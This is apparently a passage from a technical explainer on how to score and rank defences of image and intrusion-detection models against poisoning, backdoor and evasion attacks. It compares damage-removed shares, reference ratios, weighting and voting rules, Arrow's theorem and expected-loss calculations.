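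The tester can make B and E slightly more comparable by scoring B on R-Acc, the share of marked photographs that receive their correct class. In the earlier figures, B raises R-Acc from 2% to 85%, compared with 94% without an attack, so it recovers 83 of the 92 percentage points lost, a share of 0.902. B and E then both get credit for attacked photographs that the model classifies correctly, although the attacks still differ.

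Every share should be reported with two other figures. The first is the size of the original damage, because a defence that cuts attack success from 98% to 49% and one that cuts it from 2% to 1% both score 0.50. The second is how much clean accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack, which is one point for P, three for B and eight for E.

### One accuracy table for all three threats

A tester can avoid conversion by measuring accuracy under every type of attack. Chinnasamy, Yarramsetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI-Driven intrusion detection and prevention systems to safeguard 6G networks from cyber threats* for a system that detects attacks on mobile networks. They report its accuracy on four network traffic datasets, with and without their defence, under backdoor, poisoning and evasion attacks.

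The table shows their figures for two of the collections, KDD98 and Kyoto, with the improvement expressed in three ways. Error removed is the gain divided by the error without the defence. Damage removed uses the system's ordinary detection accuracy, 87% on KDD98 and 97% on Kyoto, as the result without an attack.

| Data | Threat | Without defence | With defence | Points gained | Error removed | Damage removed |
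|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD98 | Backdoor | 74% | 81.3% | 7.3 | 28% | 56% |
| KDD98 | Poisoning | 87% | 88.2% | 1.2 | 9% | Undefined |
| KDD98 | Evasion | 81% | 87.6% | 6.6 | 35% | 110% |
| Kyoto | Backdoor | 71% | 87.6% | 16.6 | 57% | 64% |
| Kyoto | Poisoning | 80% | 84.9% | 4.9 | 24.5% | 29% |
| Kyoto | Evasion | 97% | 98.2% | 1.2 | 40% | Undefined |

On KDD98, the defence gains more points against backdoors but removes a larger share of the error against evasion. It gains 7.3 points against backdoors, which is 28% of the initial 26 points of error. Against evasion, it gains 6.6 points, which is 35% of the initial 19. The ordering by points gained is also uncertain, because the difference is only 0.7 points and the table gives no margins of error.

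On Kyoto, the defence helps most against backdoors on both measures, but poisoning and evasion swap places. The defence gained 4.9 points against poisoning and 1.2 against evasion, yet it removed 24.5% of the error under poisoning and 40% under evasion. When accuracy is already near 100%, a small gain can remove a large share of the remaining errors.

Both measures are valid. Points gained measures how many more connections the system classifies correctly, and error removed measures what fraction of its mistakes are gone. But error removed counts every mistake as damage from the attack, including those the system makes when it is not under attack. The share of damage removed is meant to correct for that, but trying to calculate it reveals a more serious problem.

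On KDD98, the system without the defence is 87% accurate under poisoning, the same as in ordinary use. On Kyoto, it is 97% accurate both under evasion and in ordinary use. By these figures, neither attack did any damage for a defence to undo. On a third dataset, CIDDS-001, the undefended system scores 89% under evasion and 80% in ordinary use, so the attack appears to improve it by nine points. Either some of the attacks failed or the undefended figures come from a different model or test. Until that is clear, the table cannot support a ranking, whatever formula is used.

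The backdoor rows have another weakness, because Chinnasamy and colleagues give no attack success rate. Suppose a test contains 10,000 connections, of which 100 are malicious and carry the trigger, and the model passes 98 of those as harmless. Attack success is 98%, but removing the backdoor completely would raise accuracy by only 0.98 points. Accuracy could also rise with the backdoor still in place. A gain of 7.3 points is 730 connections, and all of them could be ordinary traffic that the retrained model handles better.

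### Ratio to the best known result

The share of damage removed makes no allowance for how hard a threat is to stop. A tester who wants to allow for that can divide by the best known result on the same test:

**ratio to best = score / best known score on the same test**

If the best known model scores 0.72 on E's test, E's ratio is 0.58/0.72 = 0.81. If somebody then publishes a model that scores 0.80, the ratio falls to 0.73, although E is no weaker. The ratio can also make a weak defence look strong when no known defence works. If the best known accuracy under some attack is 4%, a model with 3% accuracy gets a ratio of 0.75.

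#### A fixed reference for each attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, dealt with the moving target by fixing the reference. They wanted to know how well a defence copes with evasion attacks that its designers did not expect. For each attack, they trained one standard network against that same attack and recorded the best accuracy it reached at each strength. A defence's score for the attack, called UAR, is then

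**UAR = 100 × (sum of the defence's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the reference accuracies at those strengths)**

Kang and colleagues chose each attack's six strengths from a range that starts where the attack barely affects a model trained to resist it and ends where that model's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. They picked the six whose reference accuracies were closest to those for an attack that limits the change to each colour value. Artificial fog and small pixel changes therefore count as equally strong if a model trained against each does about equally well. This matches the difficulty of evasion attacks without converting their sizes, but only for the reference network.

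The combined score, mUAR, is the average UAR over six attacks, which include warping the image, adding fog or snow, and altering the image's compressed form. The table gives some of the results on photographs from 100 classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, limit on each colour value | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against changes to each colour value, strength 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
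| Against changes to each colour value, strength 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Against total change, strength 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training harder against one attack raised the score on that attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the combined score from 42.3 to 37.5. The first row, an ordinary model with no defence, gives a baseline mUAR of 14.0. The best model in the table improves on that by 36.7 points out of a possible 86.

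*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to such attacks, describes a later suite by Kaufmann and colleagues that has 18 attacks and its own combined score.

#### The competitiveness ratio

The *MultiRobustBench* leaderboard of 2023 used the same idea on a larger scale. Its developers tested 16 models on CIFAR-10 against nine types of evasion attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Besides the usual limits on pixel changes, the attacks included colour shifts, two kinds of warping and changes to the compressed image. For each attack they calculated

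**competitiveness ratio = 100 × model's accuracy / reference accuracy**

The reference accuracy is the average for three small networks (ResNet-18) that the developers trained against that exact attack. A model's average score is the mean of its ratios over all the attacks and an unattacked test, with equal weights. Its worst-case score is the lowest of those ratios.

The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Since no reference accuracy can exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means that the model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under some attack, whereas guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score. Their clean accuracy was about 72%, compared with 89% for the model with the best average score. Warping attacks were the hardest to resist, and no model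 averaged more than 38.48 against elastic warping.

The benchmark's developers criticise mUAR for giving each type of attack equal weight regardless of difficulty. This is not very convincing, because mUAR already divides each attack's total by its own reference, and the developers' average competitiveness ratio also weights attacks equally. A clearer difference is the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the reference accuracies are 80% for a weak version of an attack and 10% for a strong one, and a model scores 40% and 10%. UAR adds the accuracies before dividing, which gives 50/90, or 56. The average competitiveness ratio divides each accuracy by its reference first, which gives (50 + 100)/2, or 75. UAR therefore depends mostly on the weaker versions, where accuracies are higher.

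The order of the arithmetic can also change the ranking. The developers also tried dividing a model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, even if the two came from different attacks. The same three models led the worst-case list, but in reverse order. In an invented example, the reference accuracies for two attacks are 80% and 20%, model X scores 8% and 6%, and model Y scores 12% and 4%. Y has the higher worst-case competitiveness ratio, 15 (12/80) against X's 10 (8/80). X leads under the alternative formula, with 30 (6/20) against Y's 20 (4/20).

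The ranking also depends on how well the reference networks are trained. Suppose X scores 60% and 20% on two attacks, Y scores 40% and 30%, and the references are 80% and 35%. Y has the higher average converted score, 67.9 to 66.1. If better training raises the second reference to 50%, X leads, 57.5 to 55.0, although neither defence has changed. Small reference networks let the benchmark reward defenders for using a larger network or more data, but they also mean that a score of 100 is not the best possible result.

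### Extending the ratio to poisoning and backdoors

The competitiveness ratio so far covers only evasion. Its formal definition describes an attack as taking a finished model and an input and returning an altered input. To include poisoning and backdoors, the definition would also need attacks that alter the training data, and defenders would have to submit their training methods as well as finished models.

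The computing required would rise sharply. For evasion, the developers searched for the smallest change that made the model misclassify each image, then used the results to calculate accuracy at every attack strength. This does not work for poisoning, because each amount of poison produces a different model. Testing 16 defences against nine attacks at 20 strengths would take 2,880 training runs, without any repeats. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for about that many runs.

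The extension also needs a reference for each new threat. The equivalent of a model trained against the exact attack is one trained by a defender who knows exactly what the attacker did. Against poisoning, that defender deletes the false examples and trains on the rest. Against a backdoor, the defender adds the trigger to training photographs, labels them correctly and trains on those. Suppose both methods restore accuracy to 94%, and the tester uses R-Acc for the backdoor. The reference for evasion is an adversarially trained model, which E already is, so its ratio is 1 by construction.

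| Defence | Share of damage removed | Ratio to an informed defender |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75 | 88/94 = 0.94 |
| B | 0.918 | 85/94 = 0.90 |
| E | 0.617 | 58/58 = 1.00 |

By the share of damage removed, the backdoor remover ranks first and the adversarially trained model last. Ranking by the ratio to an informed defender reverses the order completely. The filter's ratio equals its retained accuracy, so the two have the same high do-nothing value.

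The share measures how close a defence comes to undoing the attack, and the ratio measures how close it comes to the best current defence. The ratio is useful to researchers looking for room for improvement. The share is more relevant to the road-sign team, because a misread stop sign is equally dangerous whether or not a better defence exists.

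## Combining the scores into one ranking

Suppose the team can buy one of three packages, X, Y or Z. Each contains several defences, and testers have run each package against all three threats. The scores below are invented, and each is the share of a threat's damage that the package removed.

| Package | Poisoning | Backdoor | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
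| Z | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Each package beats each of the others on at least one threat, so the team can't rule any out without deciding how much each threat matters. Four common rules for combining the scores produce three different winners.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | X |
| Mean with double weight on evasion | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Z |
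| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Y |

### What each rule assumes

Anyone who ranks defences by the arithmetic mean accepts that a point gained against one threat fully makes up for a point lost against another. X ranks above Y on the mean because its leads of 0.30 on poisoning and 0.30 on backdoors outweigh its deficit of 0.45 on evasion. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), who propose ranking systems by voting in *Vote'n'Rank*, question whether a strong result on one task should make up for a weak result on another.

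The mean is easier to defend as a forecast. If the three types of attack are equally common and would do equal damage to an undefended system, X would prevent 65% of the total damage. The weights are then attack frequencies, or expected losses if the damage differs between types, and the team needs evidence for them.

Ranking by the minimum score assumes an attacker who knows the package's weakest point and can exploit it. That attacker would use evasion against X and a backdoor against Z. But someone on the road with a sheet of stickers may have no way to add photographs to the training data. The ranking also depends only on each package's lowest score, so a package with 0.61 on all three threats ranks above one with 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99.

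If the evasion test searches for the worst case and the backdoor test uses one known trigger, a package's minimum score will usually be its evasion score, so ranking by the minimum mostly compares packages on evasion.

The team may expect both kinds of attacker. Suppose a share r of attackers choose a threat at random and the rest go for the weakest point. If all attacks are equally damaging, the expected score is

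**r × arithmetic mean + (1 − r) × minimum**

Y scores highest when r is below about 0.88, Z when r is between about 0.88 and 0.92, and X when r is above that. X is therefore the best choice only if fewer than about 8% of attackers look for the weakest point.

The geometric mean allows partial compensation. It depends on ratios, so doubling one score makes up for halving another, and raising X's evasion score from 0.15 to 0.30 would help as much as doubling any other score. A single zero makes the whole result zero. In this example the rule barely separates Y from Z, which would tie if Z's backdoor score were 0.36 instead of 0.35.

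### The dispute over DEEPSEC

DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing evasion attacks and defences, summarised each defence by its average result over many attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that averaging was wrong because security, unlike ordinary reliability, requires a worst-case analysis.

Carlini explained that a DEEPSEC score of 60% means an attacker who chooses an attack at random, in two steps, fails 60% of the time. The attacker first picks a type of limit on the perturbation, choosing a limit on the change to each value half the time, on the total change 45% of the time, and on the number of changed pixels 5% of the time. The attacker then picks at random one of the attacks designed for that limit. No attacker would behave like this, so Carlini called the average uninformative.

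Averaging also led to a wrong ranking. NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, had the platform's highest average on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, direct attacks had already shown NAT to be less accurate than the PGD-based training of Madry and colleagues under every measure of distortion.

An average over attacks is easy to inflate. Suppose a model is 20% accurate under a strong attack and 90% accurate under a weak one, an average of 55%. If the tester adds three more weak attacks, each with 90% accuracy, the average rises to 76%, but an attacker who uses the strong attack still succeeds as often as before. The minimum stays at 20%, because adding an attack can never raise it.

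There is still a case for averaging over attacks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do so in *CMMR*, a scoring framework for evasion defences, although they cite Carlini's objection to DEEPSEC's averages. They assume that the evaluator does not know which attacks a model is vulnerable to, so they treat every attack as equally probable. Another reason to average is that real attackers don't always use the strongest method. Some fooled the phishing detector with cropped and blurred images.

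The minimum is also sensitive to errors, because it depends on one result. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of a simple attack 16 times, the attack's success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each attack runs only once, chance may decide which result is lowest. Averaging over several attacks reduces this noise, but repeating each test is better because it does so without changing what the score measures.

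For attacks of one type, Carlini has the stronger argument. An attacker who can run one pixel attack can usually run several and keep the one that works. Even the lowest accuracy over separate attacks can therefore overstate the defence's robustness. If two attacks each make the model misclassify a different 30% of the photographs, accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but 40% against an attacker who tries both.

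His argument is weaker across poisoning, backdoors and evasion, because the attackers may be different people with different access. An average over them can be a reasonable forecast only if its weights are estimates of how often each attack happens. DEEPSEC's mix of 50%, 45% and 5% was not such an estimate. Reporting both figures, as MultiRobustBench does, at least lets readers see when the average hides a weak point.

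DEEPSEC's results had problems that a different averaging rule would not have fixed. Its developers created attacks on an undefended model and replayed them against the defended ones, so even the minimum score would have come from attacks that took no account of the defence. They also calculated percentages from different sets of images. Against one defence, an attack called LLC appeared to beat its stronger successor, ILLC, by 39% to 16.3%. But they tested LLC on only 134 images and ILLC on 1,000, so LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

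### Equal and expert weights

Equal weights may look neutral, but they are as much a choice as any others. Let w be the weight on evasion, with the remainder split equally between poisoning and backdoors. The weighted means are

**X = 0.90 − 0.75w**

**Y = 0.60**

**Z = 0.575 + 0.175w**

X ranks first under equal weights (w = 0.33), but Z overtakes it at w = 0.35, and Y does too at w = 0.40. A team that is unsure whether evasion deserves a third of the weight or slightly more therefore cannot tell whether X or Z is better.

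Y never ranks first when poisoning and backdoors have equal weights. It can rank first if the team puts little weight on poisoning. With weights of 0.10 on poisoning and 0.45 each on backdoors and evasion, Y scores 0.60, Z 0.575 and X 0.56.

Experts can supply weights based on knowledge that the test results don't contain, such as who has access to the training data. But asking them how important each attack is can produce misleading weights. Weights of 0.50 for evasion and 0.25 for poisoning mean that a one-point gain in protection against evasion makes up for a two-point loss against poisoning, and an expert who calls evasion "twice as important" may not mean that. It is safer to ask how far the poisoning score could fall before a rise in the evasion score from 0.15 to 0.60 stopped being worthwhile.

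The answer also depends on how the team converts the scores. Suppose it divides the evasion scores by the best of the three, 0.75, and leaves the others alone. X's evasion score becomes 0.20, Y's 0.80 and Z's 1. With equal weights, the means are 0.67 for X and Y and 0.72 for Z, so Z wins instead of X. An expert's weights therefore apply only to scores on the scale the expert saw.

The geometric mean avoids this problem. Dividing all the evasion scores by 0.75 multiplies every package's geometric mean by the same amount, so the order stays Y, Z, X. This works only for scales with a true zero, because adding a constant to the scores for one threat can change the order.

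### Weights computed from the data

Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid the disagreement between experts, so they calculated weights from the results. They tested models under four evasion attacks at 20 perturbation strengths and recorded accuracy and four measures of how much the attack had altered the images. They based each measure's weight on its entropy, which is high when the values are evenly spread out and low when a few values make up most of the total:

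**Hⱼ = −(1 / ln m) × Σᵢ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ**

**weightⱼ = (1 − Hⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − Hₖ)**

Here m is the number of values for measure j, and fᵢⱼ is the i-th value divided by the total for that measure. If all the values are equal, H is 1 and the weight is 0. The more the values differ, the larger the weight. Liu and colleagues then adjust the weights until the combined score correlates as strongly as possible with the original measures.

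They argue that the more a measure varies between models, the more it matters to the evaluation. The method is reproducible and does not require experts to agree. But their argument is about differences between models, while their formula compares values at different perturbation strengths. Accuracy may have received the largest weight partly because it falls steeply as the perturbation grows.

Applying the entropy formula to X, Y and Z gives poisoning a weight of 0.06, backdoors 0.29 and evasion 0.66. Z ranks first with 0.64, ahead of Y with 0.60 and X with 0.41. Evasion receives two-thirds of the weight only because X scores so badly on it. If X's evasion score rose to 0.60, the weight on evasion would fall from 0.66 to 0.07, even with no change in the attackers.

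The formula can also hide a serious weakness. If all three packages scored 0.10 on poisoning, poisoning would get zero weight, even though every package would leave the system almost undefended against it. Reducing the weight is also unnecessary, because a threat on which every package scores the same adds the same amount to every weighted mean and cannot affect the order.

Spread therefore shows which threat separates the packages in this list. This helps decide where to repeat a test, but it is not evidence of how common or harmful an attack is.

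### Counting one threat twice

A scorer can unintentionally double a threat's weight by splitting it into two categories while keeping each of the others as one. Suppose a test suite has one score for poisoning, one for evasion and two for backdoors (patch triggers and blended triggers). If each package scores the same on both kinds of trigger, weighting the four scores equally gives X 0.71, Y 0.60 and Z 0.56. If the suite split evasion instead, evasion would get double weight and Z would rank first.

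CMMR gives separate weights to measures that contain much the same information. Accuracy has a weight of 0.49, the four measures of image distortion total 0.43, and an extra balancing term makes up the rest. Among the four distortion measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is calculated directly from the mean squared error. A third, the distance between the original and altered images, also depends on the squared differences between pixels.

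Rofin and colleagues offer two remedies. Weighted aggregation gives each test in a group of n a weight of 1/n, so every group counts equally however many tests it contains. Two-step aggregation ranks the systems within each group and then combines the group rankings.

They tried both methods on seven language models, using measures of performance, efficiency and fairness. Each task had four efficiency measures: power, running time, processor time and estimated carbon emissions. The ordinary vote favoured the small "distilled" models because so many of the measures were of efficiency. Weighting the groups put DistilBERT, one of the distilled models, first, followed by ALBERT and BERT. The two-step method put ALBERT first, BERT second and DistilBERT third.

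The winner still depends on how the scorer defines the groups. The NIST taxonomy treats backdoor poisoning as a type of poisoning, so a scorer could reasonably put those two threats in one group and evasion in another. If the groups have equal weight, evasion counts for half the score and the other two threats for a quarter each, which again makes Z the winner. If each threat is its own group, the same results make X the winner.

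### Averages of stars and severity labels

Some comparisons use ratings instead of measurements. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020), a survey of evasion research, gives each defence one to three stars for strength, complexity, experimental setup and research impact. A reader who wants a single ranking may be tempted to average the four ratings.

Complexity would have to be left out or reversed, because more stars in that column appear to mean a more complicated defence. The lightweight methods that transform the input have one star, and most of the certified defences have three. Averaging all four columns unchanged would therefore raise a defence's score for being complicated.

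The remaining stars are only ordinal. One form of adversarial training, listed as Robust Training, has two stars in each of the other columns. Defensive distillation, which smooths the model's outputs, has one for strength, two for experimental setup and three for research impact. The table shows the two defences' averages under different ways of converting stars to numbers.

| Values of one, two and three stars | Robust Training | Defensive distillation |
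|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

All three sets of values keep the stars in the right order, but one produces a tie, another ranks distillation higher and the third ranks Robust Training higher. The average also mixes how good a defence is with how well known it is. Distillation has three stars for influence, but Liu and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner declared it ineffective in 2017. Someone choosing a defence would do better to look at the strength column alone.

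The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, involves a similar conversion on a larger scale. In version 3.1, an analyst records how close an attacker has to be, and the formula converts this to a number: 0.85 for network access, 0.62 for adjacent-network access, 0.55 for local access and 0.20 for physical access. The formula then multiplies that number by the numbers for other answers. The drop from local to physical access is five times as large as the drop from adjacent to local, and the sizes of these drops affect which flaws score higher.

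Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected in 2018 that the CVSS scoring formula had no adequate formal or empirical justification. People usually defend such a formula by arguing that its numbers can be useful if they rank real flaws in the same order as experts would. CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, relies on that idea more openly. Its designers grouped similar combinations of answers, asked experts to compare the groups, and built a table of scores from the comparisons.

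That approach could work for defences if specialists compared realistic packages and their judgements agreed. The ranking would still reflect expert opinion rather than a measurement of the damage each defence prevented.

### Voting over rankings

A voting method treats the ranking of the packages on each threat as a ballot. It uses only their order, so the team does not have to convert the scores to a common scale.

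| Threat | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | X | Z | Y |
| Backdoor | X | Y | Z |
| Evasion | Z | Y | X |

*Vote'n'Rank* includes eight voting rules. Plurality counts first places. With three packages, Borda gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, and Dowdall gives 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The threshold rule selects the package that comes last least often. Baldwin repeatedly removes the package with the lowest Borda score. The Condorcet rule selects a package that beats each of the others on more threats than it loses, and Copeland and minimax extend this to cases where no such package exists.

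All eight choose X. It wins two of the three ballots, and would still win if its evasion score were 0 instead of 0.15, because a ranking does not record the size of a gap. Voting avoids a questionable conversion but discards this information, which may matter most to the operator.

The choice of rule can change the ranking a lot when there are more systems. On GLUE, a language benchmark, the human baseline ranks 15th by arithmetic mean. Rofin and colleagues found that it rose to second under the plurality and Dowdall rules, because people had the best score on several tasks. They acknowledge that there is no correct ranking to check either result against.

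The Condorcet, Copeland and minimax rules can also handle missing scores by comparing two systems only on tests where both have scores. This wouldn't help with the team's original table, where no two defences have scores on the same test.

#### A three-way cycle

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose a harder backdoor test lowers X's score from 0.90 to 0.50, and nothing else changes:

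- X beats Z on poisoning (0.90 to 0.80) and backdoors (0.50 to 0.35).
- Z beats Y on poisoning (0.80 to 0.60) and evasion (0.75 to 0.60).
- Y beats X on backdoors (0.60 to 0.50) and evasion (0.60 to 0.15).

X beats Z, Z beats Y, and Y beats X, so whichever package the team chooses, another beats it on two of the three threats. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found similar cycles in language model results. They compared models on formal logic questions by accuracy, running time and output length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, and each won on two of the three measures. When they searched different sets of three measures, they found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

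Borda always produces an order, sometimes with ties, but adding packages nobody would buy can change that order. On the original scores, X has 4 points, Z 3 and Y 2. Suppose a seller enters two more packages, one scoring 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 on poisoning, backdoors and evasion, and the other 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. Both are worse than Y and Z on every threat but beat X on evasion. With five packages, first place is worth four points and last place none, so Z now has 9 points and X and Y have 8 each. Z has moved from second place to first, although the threat scores of Z and X have not changed.

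Rofin and colleagues added systems to the GLUE leaderboard in random order and counted how often a new system changed the order of existing ones. This happened about eight times per run on average under Borda and about three times under Copeland. It never happened with the arithmetic mean, since a system's mean does not depend on the other systems' scores.

#### Arrow's theorem

These failures are examples of a general result. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn several rankings into one. With at least three options and at least two rankings to combine, he proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

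- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a consistent order, without cycles.
- If one package is ahead of another on every threat, it is ahead in the result.
- The order of two packages depends only on how those two compare on each threat, and not on any other package.
- No single threat always decides the result.

Majority voting gives no consistent order in the cycle above. The Borda count breaks the requirement that the order of two packages should not depend on the other packages. Ranking by evasion alone would avoid both problems, but the poisoning and backdoor scores would then have no effect on the ranking.

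#### When scores are comparable across threats

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. The arithmetic mean uses the sizes of the scores, but this avoids Arrow's result only if scores on different threats can be compared. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that the result still holds if each set of scores is on its own interval scale, with no way of relating one scale to another.

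The rules the team can use depend on which comparisons it can justify. If it can say that 0.15 on evasion is worse protection than 0.35 on backdoors, even without knowing how much worse, it can identify each package's weakest point and use the minimum. To use the arithmetic mean, it has to be able to compare gains, for example by saying that a rise of 0.10 on evasion is worth as much as a rise of 0.10 on poisoning. The geometric mean needs neither comparison, provided that each scale has a true zero and all the scores are positive, but the team has to accept that equal percentage gains are equally valuable.

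Shares of damage removed do not establish any of these comparisons by themselves, because they count different events for each threat.

### When rankings avoid the impossibility

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real measurements may not produce them all. In the February 2026 paper *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns, each of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent order and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

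In a single-peaked pattern, the scorer can arrange the packages along a line so that each threat has one best package, and packages rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three packages, at least one never comes last. In a group-separable pattern, any set of three or more packages can be divided into two groups so that, on every threat, one whole group ranks above the other, although which group ranks higher can vary by threat. In the third pattern, near agreement, the rankings for any two threats differ in the order of at most one pair of packages. The guarantees for the single-peaked and group-separable patterns also require an odd number of rankings.

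The original scores for X, Y and Z are group-separable, because X ranks above both Y and Z on poisoning and backdoors and below both on evasion. Majority voting therefore gives a consistent order of X, Z, Y, even though the scores are not single-peaked (each package comes last on one threat). Lowering X's backdoor score to 0.50 puts X between Y and Z on that threat, so the scores are no longer group-separable and majority voting produces the cycle.

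Gordienko and colleagues examined how often such patterns occur, using results for 22 language models in 57 subjects. They formed 83 sets of three or more models and combined up to six measures, four of accuracy and two of efficiency. The table gives the results for sets of three measures.

| Measures combined | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
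| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The patterns were almost universal when the measures were versions of the same thing, and much less common when they measured different things. They were also less common in larger sets of models. In OpenML, another collection, only four of 80 datasets had one of the patterns, although 40 had a consistent majority order anyway.

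#### Whether the condition is plausible here

Poisoning, backdoor and evasion scores depend on different defences and attacks, so they probably resemble the bottom row of the table more than the top. Near agreement is particularly unlikely. Even in the original example, the poisoning and evasion rankings put two of the three pairs in opposite orders.

A single-peaked pattern is plausible if three packages have the same budget but one spends it mostly on training data, one mostly on inputs at the time of use, and one equally on both. The even split may then come second on every threat. If Z's poisoning score were 0.50 instead of 0.80, X, Y and Z would fit this description, with Y in the middle. Unrelated commercial products would have no such reason to fit a single-peaked pattern, and the chance of a cycle would grow with the number of products.

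The team can check its own rankings for these patterns in a few minutes. If the rankings fit none of them, Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing whether the majority order is still consistent, and then whether one option beats all the others. If neither is true, they take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and choose from that group based on the application's needs. They also recommend checking how much the result depends on the test questions. When they resampled the questions for three measures, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, but the complete ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

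Even if the majority order is consistent, the team may not have a good reason to buy the package it ranks first. On the original scores, the order is consistent but puts X first, even though X gives almost no protection against evasion. In the version with the cycle, the smallest group contains all three packages, so the team would still have to choose according to the attackers it expects.

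## Measuring defences in a shared unit of harm, cost or guarantee

The team would not need to convert or weight scores if it could measure one quantity for all three threats. That quantity might be the money an attack costs the operator, the effort it takes the attacker, the largest attack a defence is proven to withstand, or the share of attacked inputs that get past a detector. Each has a real unit, which avoids the arbitrary weights of a combined score, but each needs assumptions or data that ordinary tests don't supply.

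### Expected loss

The expected loss from a threat over a year is

**expected loss = attempt probability × harm × success**

Harm is the average damage from one attempt against the undefended system. Success is measured relative to that system, so it is 1 without a defence. With a defence, it is 1 minus the share of damage the defence removes. The loss a defence avoids is therefore the attempt probability times the harm times the share of damage removed. The probabilities and harms in the table are invented.

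| Defence | Yearly attempt probability | Harm per attempt | Share of damage removed | Loss avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, the data filter | 0.02 | $1m | 0.75 | $15,000 |
| B, the backdoor remover | 0.01 | $20m | 0.918 | $184,000 |
| E, the adversarially trained model | 0.5 | $0.3m | 0.617 | $93,000 |

B avoids about twice as much loss as E, although evasion attempts are 50 times as likely as backdoor attempts. P removes a larger share of the damage than E but ranks last, because poisoning would cause only $20,000 in losses a year without a defence, compared with $150,000 for evasion.

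The ranking of B and E depends on the probability of a backdoor attempt. If that probability is 0.5% instead of 1%, B avoids about $92,000 and falls just behind E. A team that cannot tell these two probabilities apart therefore cannot say which defence is worth more.

The calculation also assumes that harm is proportional to the share of damage, which may be wrong for backdoors. Suppose most of the $20m is the cost of a single serious accident, and the attacker puts stickers on 30 signs. B leaves an attack success rate of 8%. If the signs are independent, the model has a 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%, chance of misreading at least one. B then prevents only 8% of the loss, about $16,000 a year. The team therefore has to decide first whether the harm comes from each misread sign or from the first one.

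Some errors are also much worse than others. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) accounts for this with a cost matrix, which sets a separate cost for mistaking each class for each other class. Suppose reading a stop sign as a speed limit costs 100 units and reading it as any other sign costs 5. Under attack, one model reads 5% of stop signs as speed limits and 35% as other signs, for an average cost of 6.75 per stop sign. A second reads 30% as speed limits and 5% as other signs, for an average of 30.25. The second model has higher robust accuracy, 65% against 60%, but its errors cost more than four times as much.

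The paper uses the matrix to train models against evasion and tests them on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets. The same matrix could also weight errors caused by poisoning or a backdoor, since in those errors the model also mistakes one class for another.

### The cost of lost accuracy

The losses above occur only if somebody attacks, but a defence that lowers clean accuracy causes errors on ordinary inputs every day. Suppose the system reads a million ordinary signs a year. The table shows the loss avoided minus the cost of the extra errors, for two assumed costs per error.

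| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Extra errors per year | Net benefit at $1 per error | Net benefit at $2 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 point | 10,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| B | 3 points | 30,000 | $154,000 | $124,000 |
| E | 8 points | 80,000 | $13,000 | −$67,000 |

At $2 per error, E costs the operator more than it saves. At $1, it is still worth installing, but it ranks above B only if the yearly probability of a backdoor attempt is below about 0.23%, down from 0.5%.

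The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) sets out this trade-off in general terms. The user chooses a utility U, which can be accuracy, money or anything else the system is meant to provide. For an algorithm A, data X and manipulation M, the report defines

**robustness = U(A, M(X)) / U(A, X)**

If utility is accuracy, E scores 58/86, or 0.67. The definition works for changes to training data as well as inputs. But it is a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that is 50% accurate with or without an attack scores a perfect 1.

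The report's expected utility is more useful for choosing a defence. If q is the probability that the manipulation affects a future input, then

**expected utility = q × U(A, M(X)) + (1 − q) × U(A, X)**

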